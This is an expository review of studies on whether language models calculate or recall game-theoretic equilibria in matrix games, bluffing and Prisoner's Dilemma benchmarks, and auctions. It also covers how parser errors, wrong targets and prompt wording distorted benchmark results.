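The untuned model solved one of the 50 matrices at 5×5. Giving it solved examples cut its success at 2×2 from 34% to 10%, although such examples usually help a model by showing it the method and the answer format. It would have scored more than 10% by ignoring the payoffs and giving every action equal probability. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to copy a template instead of calculating.

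### What training on small matrices changed

Nie and colleagues trained two sets of models. They trained the first set to reproduce an equilibrium that a standard solver had found for each small matrix. They gave the second set no correct answers, and rewarded those models more for proposing strategies that were less exploitable.

Training on solver answers raised Qwen's success on 5×5 matrices from 2% to 61%, and Llama-3-8B, another small open model, reached the same score with the same training. Training with the reward was much less reliable. It raised Qwen's success to 37% on average, but the three runs scored 58%, 40% and 14%. Scoring the best of four answers overstates the models' ability, since picking the best answer requires a way to check it. When only the first answer counted, the solver-trained model solved 33% of the 5×5 matrices and the untuned model solved none.

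Neither method used matrices larger than 3×3, so the trained models couldn't have memorised solutions to the 5×5 ones. They must have learned something that carries over to larger games. The untuned model therefore failed because its ordinary training hadn't taught it the calculation in a form it could use here, not because a model of this size can't learn it.

Nie and colleagues then tested whether the trained models played equally well after the rows and columns of a matrix were reordered, a constant was added to every payoff, or every payoff was multiplied by a positive number. These changes produce equivalent matrices, so they shouldn't affect how well a model plays. Reordering changed the reward by 0.019 to 0.054 on average, and the other changes by 0.029 to 0.044. These shifts are small, but the largest is about half the 0.10 error allowed in a passing answer.

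The reordering checks rule out habits such as favouring the first row. They don't show that a model is finding an equilibrium, because much simpler rules also pass. For example, giving every action equal probability produces the same reward after any reordering. The 61% success rate on 5×5 matrices is stronger evidence against such rules, because equal probabilities solve 4% of those matrices and the safest single action solves 28%.

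### Matrix size and strategic depth

The trained models failed almost completely on 12×12 matrices. Nie and colleagues compared several versions of the test to find out whether the cause was the length of the prompt, the size of the matrix or the number of actions that matter strategically.

- **Extra text.** They added irrelevant text to 3×3 problems until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 matrices. Success stayed at 83%, so a long prompt alone doesn't cause the failure.
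- **Useless actions.** They enlarged 3×3 matrices to 12×12 with actions that no sensible player would use. The added rows pay the row player less than anything in the original matrix. Against the original rows, the added columns cost the column player more. The equilibrium stays the same, and the solver-trained model solved 95% of these matrices, compared with about 1% of ordinary 12×12 ones. It still solved 97% when the padding reached 20×20. A large matrix alone doesn't cause the failure either.
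- **Random actions.** They put the same 3×3 block in the corner of an otherwise random 12×12 matrix. The extra actions now matter, and success fell to 6%.

Nie and colleagues take the last result as evidence that the model wasn't just recognizing a small block it could already solve. But a model that solved the corner block and ignored everything else would also succeed when the added actions were useless and fail when they were random, provided the block was in the same place in both cases. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded matrices would distinguish between the two explanations. The useless actions are also easy to identify because the added rows contain unusually low numbers.

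Difficulty writing out twelve probabilities may also explain part of the failure, but not all of it. In some versions of the training, the model couldn't produce a valid list that long. But when Nie and colleagues trained a model to write its working first, 93% of its 12×12 answers were valid, and it still solved only 4% of the matrices.

### Saddle points

The safest-action rule succeeds on 72% of the 2×2 matrices without any mixing. The following game shows why. The numbers are payoffs to the row player, and the column player wants them to be low.

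| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 5 |
| Bottom | 1 | 8 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 3, while Bottom guarantees only 1, so Top is safer. The column player loses at most 3 with Left but could lose 8 with Right, so Left is safer. These choices meet at 3, which is the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column. Such a cell is called a **saddle point**, and it is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. Matching pennies has no saddle point, so its players need to randomise.

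The chance that a random matrix has a saddle point is easy to calculate if no two payoffs are equal, which is practically certain when they are drawn from a continuous range. In a matrix with m rows and n columns, a cell is a saddle point if its payoff is larger than the other m − 1 payoffs in its column and smaller than the other n − 1 payoffs in its row.

Now arrange those m + n − 1 numbers from smallest to largest. There are (m + n − 1)! equally likely orders, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For the cell to be a saddle point, the other column entries must come before it and the other row entries after it, which happens in (m − 1)!(n − 1)! of the orders. A matrix without ties can have at most one saddle point, so the probabilities for its mn cells add up:

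P(saddle point) = mn × (m − 1)!(n − 1)! / (m + n − 1)! = m!n! / (m + n − 1)!

This is 4/6, or about 67%, for a 2×2 matrix, 30% for a 3×3 and about 4% for a 5×5. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) gives the same formula for square matrices and credits it to Goldman.

Nie and colleagues used whole numbers, which allow ties and so make saddle points slightly more common. Of the 130,321 possible 2×2 matrices with entries from −9 to 9, 70% have a saddle point. In another 8%, the safest actions aren't an equilibrium but come close enough to pass the 0.10 threshold. The rule should therefore solve about 78% of 2×2 matrices, and 72% in a sample of 50 is within sampling error of that. The threshold matters more for 3×3 matrices, where the rule solved 74% although only about a third have saddle points.

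Large matrices can be easy for a different reason. When Nie and colleagues drew payoffs from a bell curve, playing every move with equal probability solved a third of the 8×8 matrices and all of the 20×20 ones. Averages of twenty random payoffs differ little from row to row, so neither player can gain much by switching.

The untuned model's 34% score on 2×2 matrices looks worse given that most of them required no mixing. But even a score of 72% wouldn't have shown that a model could calculate a mixed equilibrium. The 5×5 results are more informative, because few of those matrices have saddle points and both simple rules do badly on them.

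### How far the result extends

Nie and colleagues tested a small model under an unusually strict answer format. It had to return only its strategies, in JSON (a structured data format), so it had no room to write out the arithmetic. They also tried Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, but only 8% of its answers were valid and its average success was 1%. They don't treat this as a test of its reasoning, since most of its answers failed before anyone could score the strategies.

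The comparison with named games is also weak. Nie and colleagues report perfect accuracy on textbook games but give no table of those results. Textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma often need only a single action and aren't zero-sum, whereas the random matrices were zero-sum and required two sets of probabilities. Any of these differences, or the missing name, could explain the drop to 34%. A fairer comparison would give the same model a named game and an unnamed one with a similar equilibrium, and require the same kind of answer to both.

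*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids some of these problems by having models play the games. Four open models from the Qwen and Llama families played 48 random 2×2 games with neutral wording. At normal sampling settings, the best model played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and the worst in none. No model came close in the twelve games that required mixing, but those games are poor evidence of recall because even models that can calculate the right probabilities often fail to randomise.

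### Newer models and altered games

The gap between familiar and altered games is much smaller for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four open models on all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. On games with a clear solution, GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, stayed near the maximum score even as the solution took more steps of reasoning to find. The other three models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families of 2024, did worse as the games became harder.

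The older models tended to choose the action with the higher average payoff against an opponent who picks at random, so their mistakes don't look like recall. This rule always finds the dominant action if there is one, but it fails when a player has to anticipate what the opponent will choose. A model that follows it can respond to unfamiliar payoffs and get many games right without remembering the solution or working out an equilibrium.

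In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the payoffs of a familiar game, the ultimatum game, so that the usual behaviour would forfeit points. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, and so should have rejected any offer below 40. Each model played twenty games at each offer level, from 10 to 50 points.

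Of the twelve open models in the study, only R1-Distill, the only one trained for reasoning, set its cut-off at the right place. Two moved theirs part of the way there, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed a cut-off. Another developed one only after the payoffs changed, but put it where people usually do. The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models rests on a single reasoning model. Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, which might have done better with it on.

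Changing the wording of a problem can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic decisions, changing only the framing and style. They fitted a statistical model to predict a language model's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then tested it on another version. If the choices depended only on payoffs, it should have predicted them as well as a statistical model fitted to the new version, but it often did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was more consistent than the other four language models. Asking models to reason step by step helped on average, but not in every case.

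For 2026 frontier models, the best evidence against recall is still GENSTRAT, where GPT-6 Astra almost never made a decision that lowered its payoff in the new games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve. But none of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model on a famous game whose payoffs have been changed so that the usual answer is wrong. A model could calculate well in a game it has never seen and still rely on memory when a game looks familiar.

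## Whether benchmark scores measure how the models play

The evidence for both views comes from scores, but several steps separate a model's decision from its score. Software sends the model a prompt, cuts off the reply at a set length, extracts a move and applies the rules of the game. Researchers then compare the results with a target. They can mistake an error at any of these steps for the model's strategy.

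Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found mistakes at almost every step of their own benchmark. The benchmark consisted of a bluffing game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a word-matching game, a game of giving clues about surreal scenes, and a first-price auction. They ran 1,855 games among seven models in February 2026 and published the results in March. After checking those results against the raw replies, they withdrew several of the main findings in a corrected version.

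### Empty answers recorded as moves

The software limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning models use tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer, and some reached the limit before writing anything visible. The parser, the program that extracts a move from a reply, then filled in a fixed move. The results file did not distinguish these moves from ones the models chose.

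The worst affected model was Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the company Moonshot.

| Game | Move the parser filled in | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, and challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| First-price auction | Bid half the item's value | 88.8% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2's replies came back empty more and more often as the game went on, and the parser recorded each empty reply as a defection. Its recorded cooperation therefore fell from 77% to 5%, which the first release described as "strategic defection timing". This looked like very strong play because a player who defects never scores lower than the other player in a round. The other models, which mostly cooperated, never won a game against it.

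The auction error was even harder to notice. Two bidders had values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and the equilibrium bid was half the bidder's value. When a model gave no bid, the parser filled in this correct answer, so a model that rarely answered appeared to bid very well.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew Kimi K2's entire profile. They also withdrew GPT-5-mini's results in the bluffing game, where the parser had supplied 86% of its moves, but kept its Prisoner's Dilemma results, where the model had made 99% of the moves itself. In a later run of the bluffing game, Kimi K2.5 gave no empty replies. Comparing that run with Kimi K2's original scores would have suggested a large change in strategy, when the main difference was that the newer model answered within the limit.

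### How the errors affected other models

The filled-in moves also distorted the ratings of models that had answered every time. Easy wins against the parser's fixed moves raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. Losses to its automatic defections lowered their ratings in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 116 to 144 points. In the bluffing game, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 626 points in the original records to 136 among the five models left after the correction.

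This undid the benchmark's main result. The first release reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at the clue game, in which one player predicts how confident the other will be. Models that did well at one game did badly at the other, which would have been evidence against a single general ability. Repairing the rating method alone changed the correlation to −0.81. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun also removed the invalid moves, only four models had usable ratings in both games, and the correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85.

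With only four models, no rank correlation could have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would arise by chance 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time.

In the word-matching game, two players start with different words, and in each round both write a new word, trying to write the same one. The software gave both players the same score in every game, so the models' ratings could never have differed. The first release concluded from the identical ratings that the models found the game trivially easy. In addition, 35.7% of the recorded moves were parser artefacts, mostly scraps of unfinished replies. The second most common word recorded as a match was "word", in 62 games.

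The players matched in 99.6% of the 264 games in which the parser read every move correctly, and in 63% they matched in the first round. So the game is probably easy for models that manage to answer, though the identical ratings were not evidence of this.

### The bluffing game and its equilibrium

In the bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. At the same time, each player sets a threshold and challenges the other if that player's claim reaches it. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the other player.

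The prompts contained these payoffs, but the analysis in the first release used a different set, in which the payoff was the claimed number. In that analysis, a player holding a number v of 3 or less should bluff with probability 2/(8 − v). This gives probabilities of 2/7, 1/3 and 2/5 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which average to the published target of 0.340.

The correct target depends on when a challenge is worthwhile. If a fraction p of the claims at some level are bluffs, a challenge earns on average

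4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2,

which is zero when p is 1/3. If bluffs were more common than that, players would always challenge. If they were rarer, players would never challenge, and bluffing would be free. A player is therefore willing to challenge some of the time only when one claim in three is a bluff.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game with standard software and found an equilibrium with this property:

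- A player holding 1 claims 5 or 6, with equal probability.
- A player holding 2 claims 3 or 4, with equal probability.
- A player holding 3 or more claims honestly.

A player holds a 1 and claims 6 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and holds a 6 with probability 1/6. One in three claims of 6 is therefore a bluff (1/12 out of 3/12). The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5.

The players' thresholds make bluffing just attractive enough. At equilibrium, they set a threshold of 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and otherwise set it at 7, which means they never challenge. Opponents claim 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, so each bluff's payoff is easy to work out.

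| Claim | Average points from comparing claims | Chance of a challenge | Average result of a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3/16 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 6/16 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 9/16 | 0.25 |

For example, a bluff of 6 earns 2.50 points from the comparison and loses 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 to challenges. Every bluff nets a quarter of a point, while honestly claiming 1 or 2 earns nothing. Players with a 1 or a 2 should therefore always bluff, and it doesn't matter to them which bluff they choose.

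In the equilibrium, players holding 1 or 2 always bluff and players holding 3 never do, so the bluff rate among players with low numbers is 2/3. This conditional rate replaces the old target of 0.340. The overall rate, counting players with every number, is 1/3. The first release had compared the models' conditional rate with a target that happened to be close to this overall rate.

### What the new target did to the results

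The first release reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4% of the target. This apparent success resulted from a wrong target and from moves that the parser had filled in with an automatic claim of 1. Because a claim of 1 can never be a bluff, these moves lowered the measured bluffing rate. In the original records, the conditional rate in the last two rounds was 0.344 with the filled-in moves and 0.515 among real answers.

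The new target also changes which models seem to play well. The rates below are for players holding 1, 2 or 3.

| Model | Bluff rate | Difference from 0.340 | Difference from 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | +0.392 | +0.065 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | +0.371 | +0.044 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | +0.290 | −0.037 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | −0.049 | −0.376 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | −0.231 | −0.558 |

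Gemini 2.0 Flash was closest to equilibrium under the old target, and three models bluffed far too much. Under the new target, those three are close to equilibrium and Gemini 2.0 Flash bluffs less than half as often as it should. GPT-4o-mini bluffs too little under either target. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini gave too few real answers to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure is also somewhat uncertain, because many of its replies were cut short and the parser recovered the moves from its reasoning.

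A rate near 2/3 still doesn't mean that a model plays the equilibrium. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas the equilibrium rates are 100%, 100% and 0%. (Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing with a 3 costs nothing, because an honest claim of 3 also earns a quarter of a point. Claude Haiku's mistake in that matchup is its honesty with low numbers.)

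The target for the Prisoner's Dilemma also didn't match the game the models played. The first release described games of random length, up to a maximum that the players knew. If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts gave no information about the length. Cooperation can be part of an equilibrium when players expect the game to continue, so the models' cooperation rate of 89% to 95% among real answers is not the departure from equilibrium that the first release assumed.

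### One game in three wordings

The bluff rates depend on the prompt, even with the right target and real answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each play the bluffing game against copies of itself, ten times with each of three descriptions of the game. The original description was a narrative about claims and challenges, the formal one was academic, and the minimal one gave little more than the payoffs.

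| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The first release wrongly reported a bluffing rate of zero for both models in both new wordings, and concluded that rewording the game eliminated bluffing. The models had bluffed often, but the log for the new wordings lacked a field that the analysis program used, and the program reported the missing data as zero.

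The corrected result makes it hard to say how GPT-4o-mini plays. It seems far too honest under the original wording, but under the formal wording it bluffs at almost exactly the equilibrium rate. It isn't clear which change mattered, because only the original used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, while the new versions showed the range of allowed claims in every round. Each figure also rests on only about a hundred decisions, though that is enough to establish a jump from 0.08 to 0.67. The opponent may matter too, since Claude Haiku, with the same wording, bluffed at a rate of 0.73 in the main data and 0.59 against itself.

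### Wording and order across 15 models

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, is a larger test of wording. Its stories are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six standard games and wrote a story for each match. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. GPT-5.1 also graded the stories, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed.

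The same model wrote and graded the stories and could have repeated its mistakes, so the researchers added two checks. A program confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 stories had the right order for the intended game. Two people then classified 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed on 26.

The main score is the share of games in which two copies of a model reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. It averaged 61% across 15 models. The score does not measure skill at finding an equilibrium, since a player who picks the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets no credit. Scores in that game ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

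The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither backs down, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the main score fell by 10.6 points. These are averages across 14 models, and the models differed widely. The main score fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and several others, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

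Removing the story altogether had a larger effect. With the story alone, the models cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. With only the payoffs, they defected about 91% of the time. Most of them can evidently find the dominant action, whether by calculation or recall, but often don't choose it when defecting means something like starting an arms race. Researchers could therefore reach very different conclusions about how models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on which version they used.

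The order of the options also affects scores. In a pure coordination game, both players succeed if they choose the same option. A model that always picks the first option will coordinate perfectly with a copy of itself if both see the options in the same order. The models succeeded in 85% of these games at first, but their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 points when the researchers shuffled the options. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points.

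Random variation between runs is too small to explain these shifts. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 278 stories, the overall score typically varied by 1.6 points. Stable scores can still reflect a wording effect, because a model can respond to a misleading cue in the same way every time.

The benchmark counts an unreadable answer as a failure to reach the best outcome. This is more transparent than inventing a move, but it still treats a formatting error as a harmful choice. The effect is probably small, because every model scored at least 96% on 28 control stories where one outcome is best for everyone, so few of those answers can have been unreadable.

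### Errors that left the ranking intact

GENSTRAT, the tournament of generated card games, also had faulty rules and software, but its results held up. When its parser couldn't read a move, the software played a random legal one and recorded the substitution. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves, and never for seven of the twelve models.

Shadarevian and colleagues checked all 50 rulebooks against the software, with help from eight language-model auditors, and found errors or omissions in 34. For example, some omitted that an auction prize involved a random card, and 12 gave the wrong time for deducting a hidden cost. The audit found no fault in the software, but a later round of checks found one that had affected about 1% of matches.

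In one of the later checks, a language model rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and the researchers compared the copy with the original. To test this method, they planted errors in the software for ten games. The comparison exposed 66 of the 68 errors that affected play and raised no false alarms over harmless changes. But when they applied the method to the original games, most of its 82 warnings came from mistakes in the copies.

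Shadarevian and colleagues then replayed the two games with the software fault and two games whose wording seemed most likely to matter. No model moved by more than one rank, and the largest change in strength was 0.13 chips per game. They also replayed 542 matches from all 34 games with revised rulebooks. The models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time, slightly less often than they repeat their answers to an identical prompt. Results changed significantly for one of the seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, possibly because the models themselves had changed since the tournament.

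The ranking held up partly because of the tournament's design. Both players read the same flawed rulebook, and each played both seats of every deal, so most errors affected them equally. By contrast, the token limit in the other benchmark mainly affected models that reasoned at length, and made that difference look like a difference in strategy. Even with the same rulebook, one model may still guess a missing rule better than another, so the replays were necessary.

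### What to ask of a benchmark

Readers should expect at least the raw transcripts. Without them, Pechon-Elkins and Chun couldn't have discovered that Kimi K2's defections were empty replies. They have published their transcripts, along with a record of which moves are valid.

Reports should give the share of valid moves for each model in each game, because an overall figure can hide a problem confined to one model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parser supplied 12.6% of all moves, and nearly all of those were for one model. Analysis should stop when the share is low, as it did for Nie and colleagues with Qwen3-32B.

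Researchers who compare play with an equilibrium should solve the game the software actually runs, with the payoffs and information the players receive. This isn't always possible. For the largest GENSTRAT games, Shadarevian and colleagues had to rely on matches between models and on checks of the rules.

Finally, the results should cover several wordings of the prompt and, where players choose from a list, several orders of the options. GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate of 0.08 was accurately calculated from real moves, but only under one prompt.

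## Whether a correct bid shows that a model understood the auction

A tester can separate some of the processes that could produce the $30 bid by keeping the buyer's value the same, changing the payment rule and checking whether the model changes its bid by the right amount. A model that bids the same way under every payment rule will fail under at least one of them.

### One value under three payment rules

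Suppose an auction has three bidders. Each knows only their own value, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. Each is **risk-neutral**, meaning they care only about their average profit. The highest bidder wins and pays the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, depending on the rule. At equilibrium, a bidder with a value of $30 bids $20 under the first rule, $30 under the second and $60 under the third.

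**First price.** A winner who bids the full $30 makes no profit, so the bidder should bid less than the item is worth, which economists call **shading**. A lower bid leaves more profit but wins less often. Suppose both rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of b then beats any rival whose value is below 3b/2, and it beats both rivals with probability (3b/100)². The average profit is

(30 − b) × (3b/100)²

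This comes to $3.04 for a bid of $15, $3.60 for $20 and $2.81 for $25. For a bidder with any value v, the best bid b maximizes (v − b)b². The slope of that expression is 2vb − 3b², which is zero when b = 2v/3. So bidding two-thirds of one's value is the best reply to rivals who do the same, which makes it an equilibrium.

**Second price.** Bidding one's value is dominant, so the bid is $30.

**Third price.** With three bidders, the winner pays the lowest bid. Suppose both rivals bid twice their values. A bid of b wins if both rivals have values below t = b/2, which happens with probability (t/50)². The lower of two values spread evenly between 0 and t averages t/3, so the price averages 2t/3. The average profit is

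(t/50)² × (v − 2t/3)

The slope of t²v − 2t³/3 is 2tv − 2t², which is zero when t = v, so the best bid is 2v, or $60. This bid is risky because the bidder loses money in one win out of four, when both rivals have values above $15 and therefore bid more than $30.

Under each of the three rules, the bidder wins 36% of the time and pays an average of $20 after a win. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the equilibrium bids for n bidders as (n − 1)/n times the value under the first-price rule and (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the value under the third-price rule.

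The first-price and third-price bids are equilibrium bids rather than dominant ones, so whether they are optimal depends on what rivals do. But both remain best replies when rivals bid some other fixed share of their values, unless first-price rivals bid so little that a smaller bid is certain to win. Playing against copies of itself that bid below their values therefore doesn't justify a model's bidding differently.

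The table shows what several processes would bid for the $30 buyer.

| Process | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the value as a spending limit | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Always shades by a third | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Recalls the right formula for each rule | $20 | $30 | $60 |
| Works out the payoffs | $20 | $30 | $60 |

Three correct bids would rule out the fixed habits in the first two rows, but wouldn't show whether the model calculated the bids or recalled the formulas. The third-price auction is the hardest to get right by luck, because it requires a bid of twice what the item is worth. Its formula is also less familiar, since third-price auctions are mostly found in laboratory experiments.

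### Older models and their bidding habits

Zhu and colleagues ran nearly this test in the three-bidder auctions of their September 2026 study. They deliberately chose four older models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes. The table shows each model's average bid as a share of its value.

| Model | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | *0.67* | *1.00* | *2.00* |
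| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o's figures are the most reliable, with at least 3,600 bids under each rule, pooled over many versions of the prompt, compared with 150 to 330 for the other models. GPT-4o raised its bid by 6% of its value between the first-price and second-price auctions, when it should have raised it by 33%. It didn't raise its bid at all for the third-price auction, when it should have doubled it.

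GPT-4o seems to have habitually bid a little below its value, whichever rule applied. It stated this intention in 66%, 68% and 60% of its plans under the three rules. The habit is roughly right in a first-price auction, although GPT-4o didn't bid low enough. Against rivals who also bid 0.82 of their values, it would earn about 18% less than by bidding two-thirds of its value. Under the second-price rule, the same habit loses auctions that the bidder should win, and under the third-price rule it is badly wrong. A tester who ran only first-price auctions could have concluded that GPT-4o understood why bidders bid below their values.

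The plans contain first-price logic even in second-price auctions. In one, GPT-4o had a value of $34 and bid $33.90 to keep a profit if it won, although its bid wouldn't have set the price it paid. Zhu and colleagues sorted the second-price plans by their main idea and found this profit-margin logic in 63% of Gemini's, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Gemma's plans more often focused on the risk of overpaying. The largest errors came from plans that didn't clearly relate the bid to the value, where bids were too low by an average of $4.84.

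Earlier benchmarks couldn't reveal a habit like this if they reported only one auction score per model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024 in eight games, with ten copies of the same model playing together. Scores in the sealed-bid auction ranged from 2.5 to 37.1 out of 100. The smallest of three Llama 3.1 models scored highest, while the largest scored 14.7 and GPT-4o scored 20.8. It would be odd if the smallest Llama model understood auctions best, so these scores are probably a poor measure of understanding.

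### Why models bid better on an ascending clock

Zhu and colleagues also kept the second-price rule and changed how the models bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in 50-cent steps. At each price, every remaining bidder chooses whether to stay or leave, without learning whether others have left. The last bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last left. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value, which gives the same result as bidding one's value in a sealed second-price auction.

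| Model | Mean error, sealed bid | Mean error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock makes the right choice easier to see. Suppose the price is $12 and the buyer's value is $30. The worst possible profit from planning to stay until $30 is zero, which is also the best possible profit from leaving now. So staying is at least as good, whatever the rivals do. Once the price passes $30, leaving guarantees zero, and a buyer who stays can only win at a loss.

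A sealed bid doesn't allow such a simple comparison. The worst result of bidding $30 is zero, but the best result of bidding $25 is a profit of $30, if both rivals bid nothing. To see that $30 is still the better bid, the buyer has to compare the two bids against every possible pair of rival bids. The economist Shengwu Li introduced the term "obviously strategy-proof" in 2017 for procedures like the clock, in which the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

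A clock auction ends before the winner drops out, so it shows only the losers' limits. Losers tend to have lower values, and shading by a given percentage amounts to fewer dollars on a low value. This could exaggerate the improvement a little, but it can't explain a fall from $5.30 to $0.30.

Which feature of the clock helps is less clear. Besides removing the hypothetical cases, the clock replaces a number with a yes-or-no choice and shows the price directly. Two changes to the wording of sealed-bid instructions suggest that the clock format isn't essential. When Zhu and colleagues spelled out what happens after winning and losing, the average shortfall across the four models fell from $2.67 to $1.13. Shah and colleagues told bidders to imagine their sealed bid as an automatic exit price on a clock. The average distance from the equilibrium bid, as a percentage of the average equilibrium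 bid, fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 26.3% to 13.5% for Gemma, but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been bidding quite accurately.

Good play in a clock auction is weaker evidence of understanding than a good sealed bid, because a model that knows only its spending limit will play perfectly. A model can also understand the auction and get no score. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the dominant strategy but never went through the price steps, so the software recorded no bids.

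Zhu and colleagues tried a similar change in a school-choice problem, where students do best by ranking four schools in their true order of preference. When the models submitted full rankings, they put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. In a step-by-step version, where the models were asked whether a particular school was the student's favourite, there were no ranking errors. But when a student got a place after one answer, there was no pair of schools to compare. When the researchers counted individual answers instead, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made 16 errors in 194 decisions and Gemma 3 had made 16 in 210, so they didn't claim an improvement.

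### The same rule in different words

Newer models make almost no mistakes in the standard second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the models' bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Claude Sonnet 5's bids matched its values exactly.

The researchers then reworded the payment rule. In the standard wording, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The new wording defines each bidder's "price to win" as the highest bid placed by anyone else, and a bidder who bids more than this price wins and pays it. The auction is the same, because when a bidder wins, the highest rival bid is the second-highest bid overall.

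Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to about $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid their values. In 145 plans, most of them written for the new wording, Sonnet derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and concluded that it should bid (n − 1)/n of its value, where n is the number of bidders. That formula is correct for a first-price auction, but the auction Sonnet faced was a different kind. With three bidders, the formula gives a bid of $20 on an item valued at $30.

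Sonnet probably bid two-thirds of its value almost every time. The correct bid is the full value, so this mistake would produce an average error of a third of the average value, or about $8.17, which is close to the error that Zhu and colleagues measured.

One explanation is that Sonnet recognised the auction from the phrase "second-highest" and recalled the solution. The new wording omits that phrase, so Sonnet may have assumed the more familiar sealed-bid auction, in which winners pay what they bid. If so, its perfect bids under the standard wording are only weak evidence that it could work out the consequences of a payment rule.

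But a model that calculates everything could make the same mistake by misreading the rule. "Price to win" could suggest the amount a bidder has to offer, and a bidder who believed that the winner pays their own bid would be right to bid less than the item is worth to them. The failure therefore shows that Sonnet's bids depended on the wording, but not that it recalled them.

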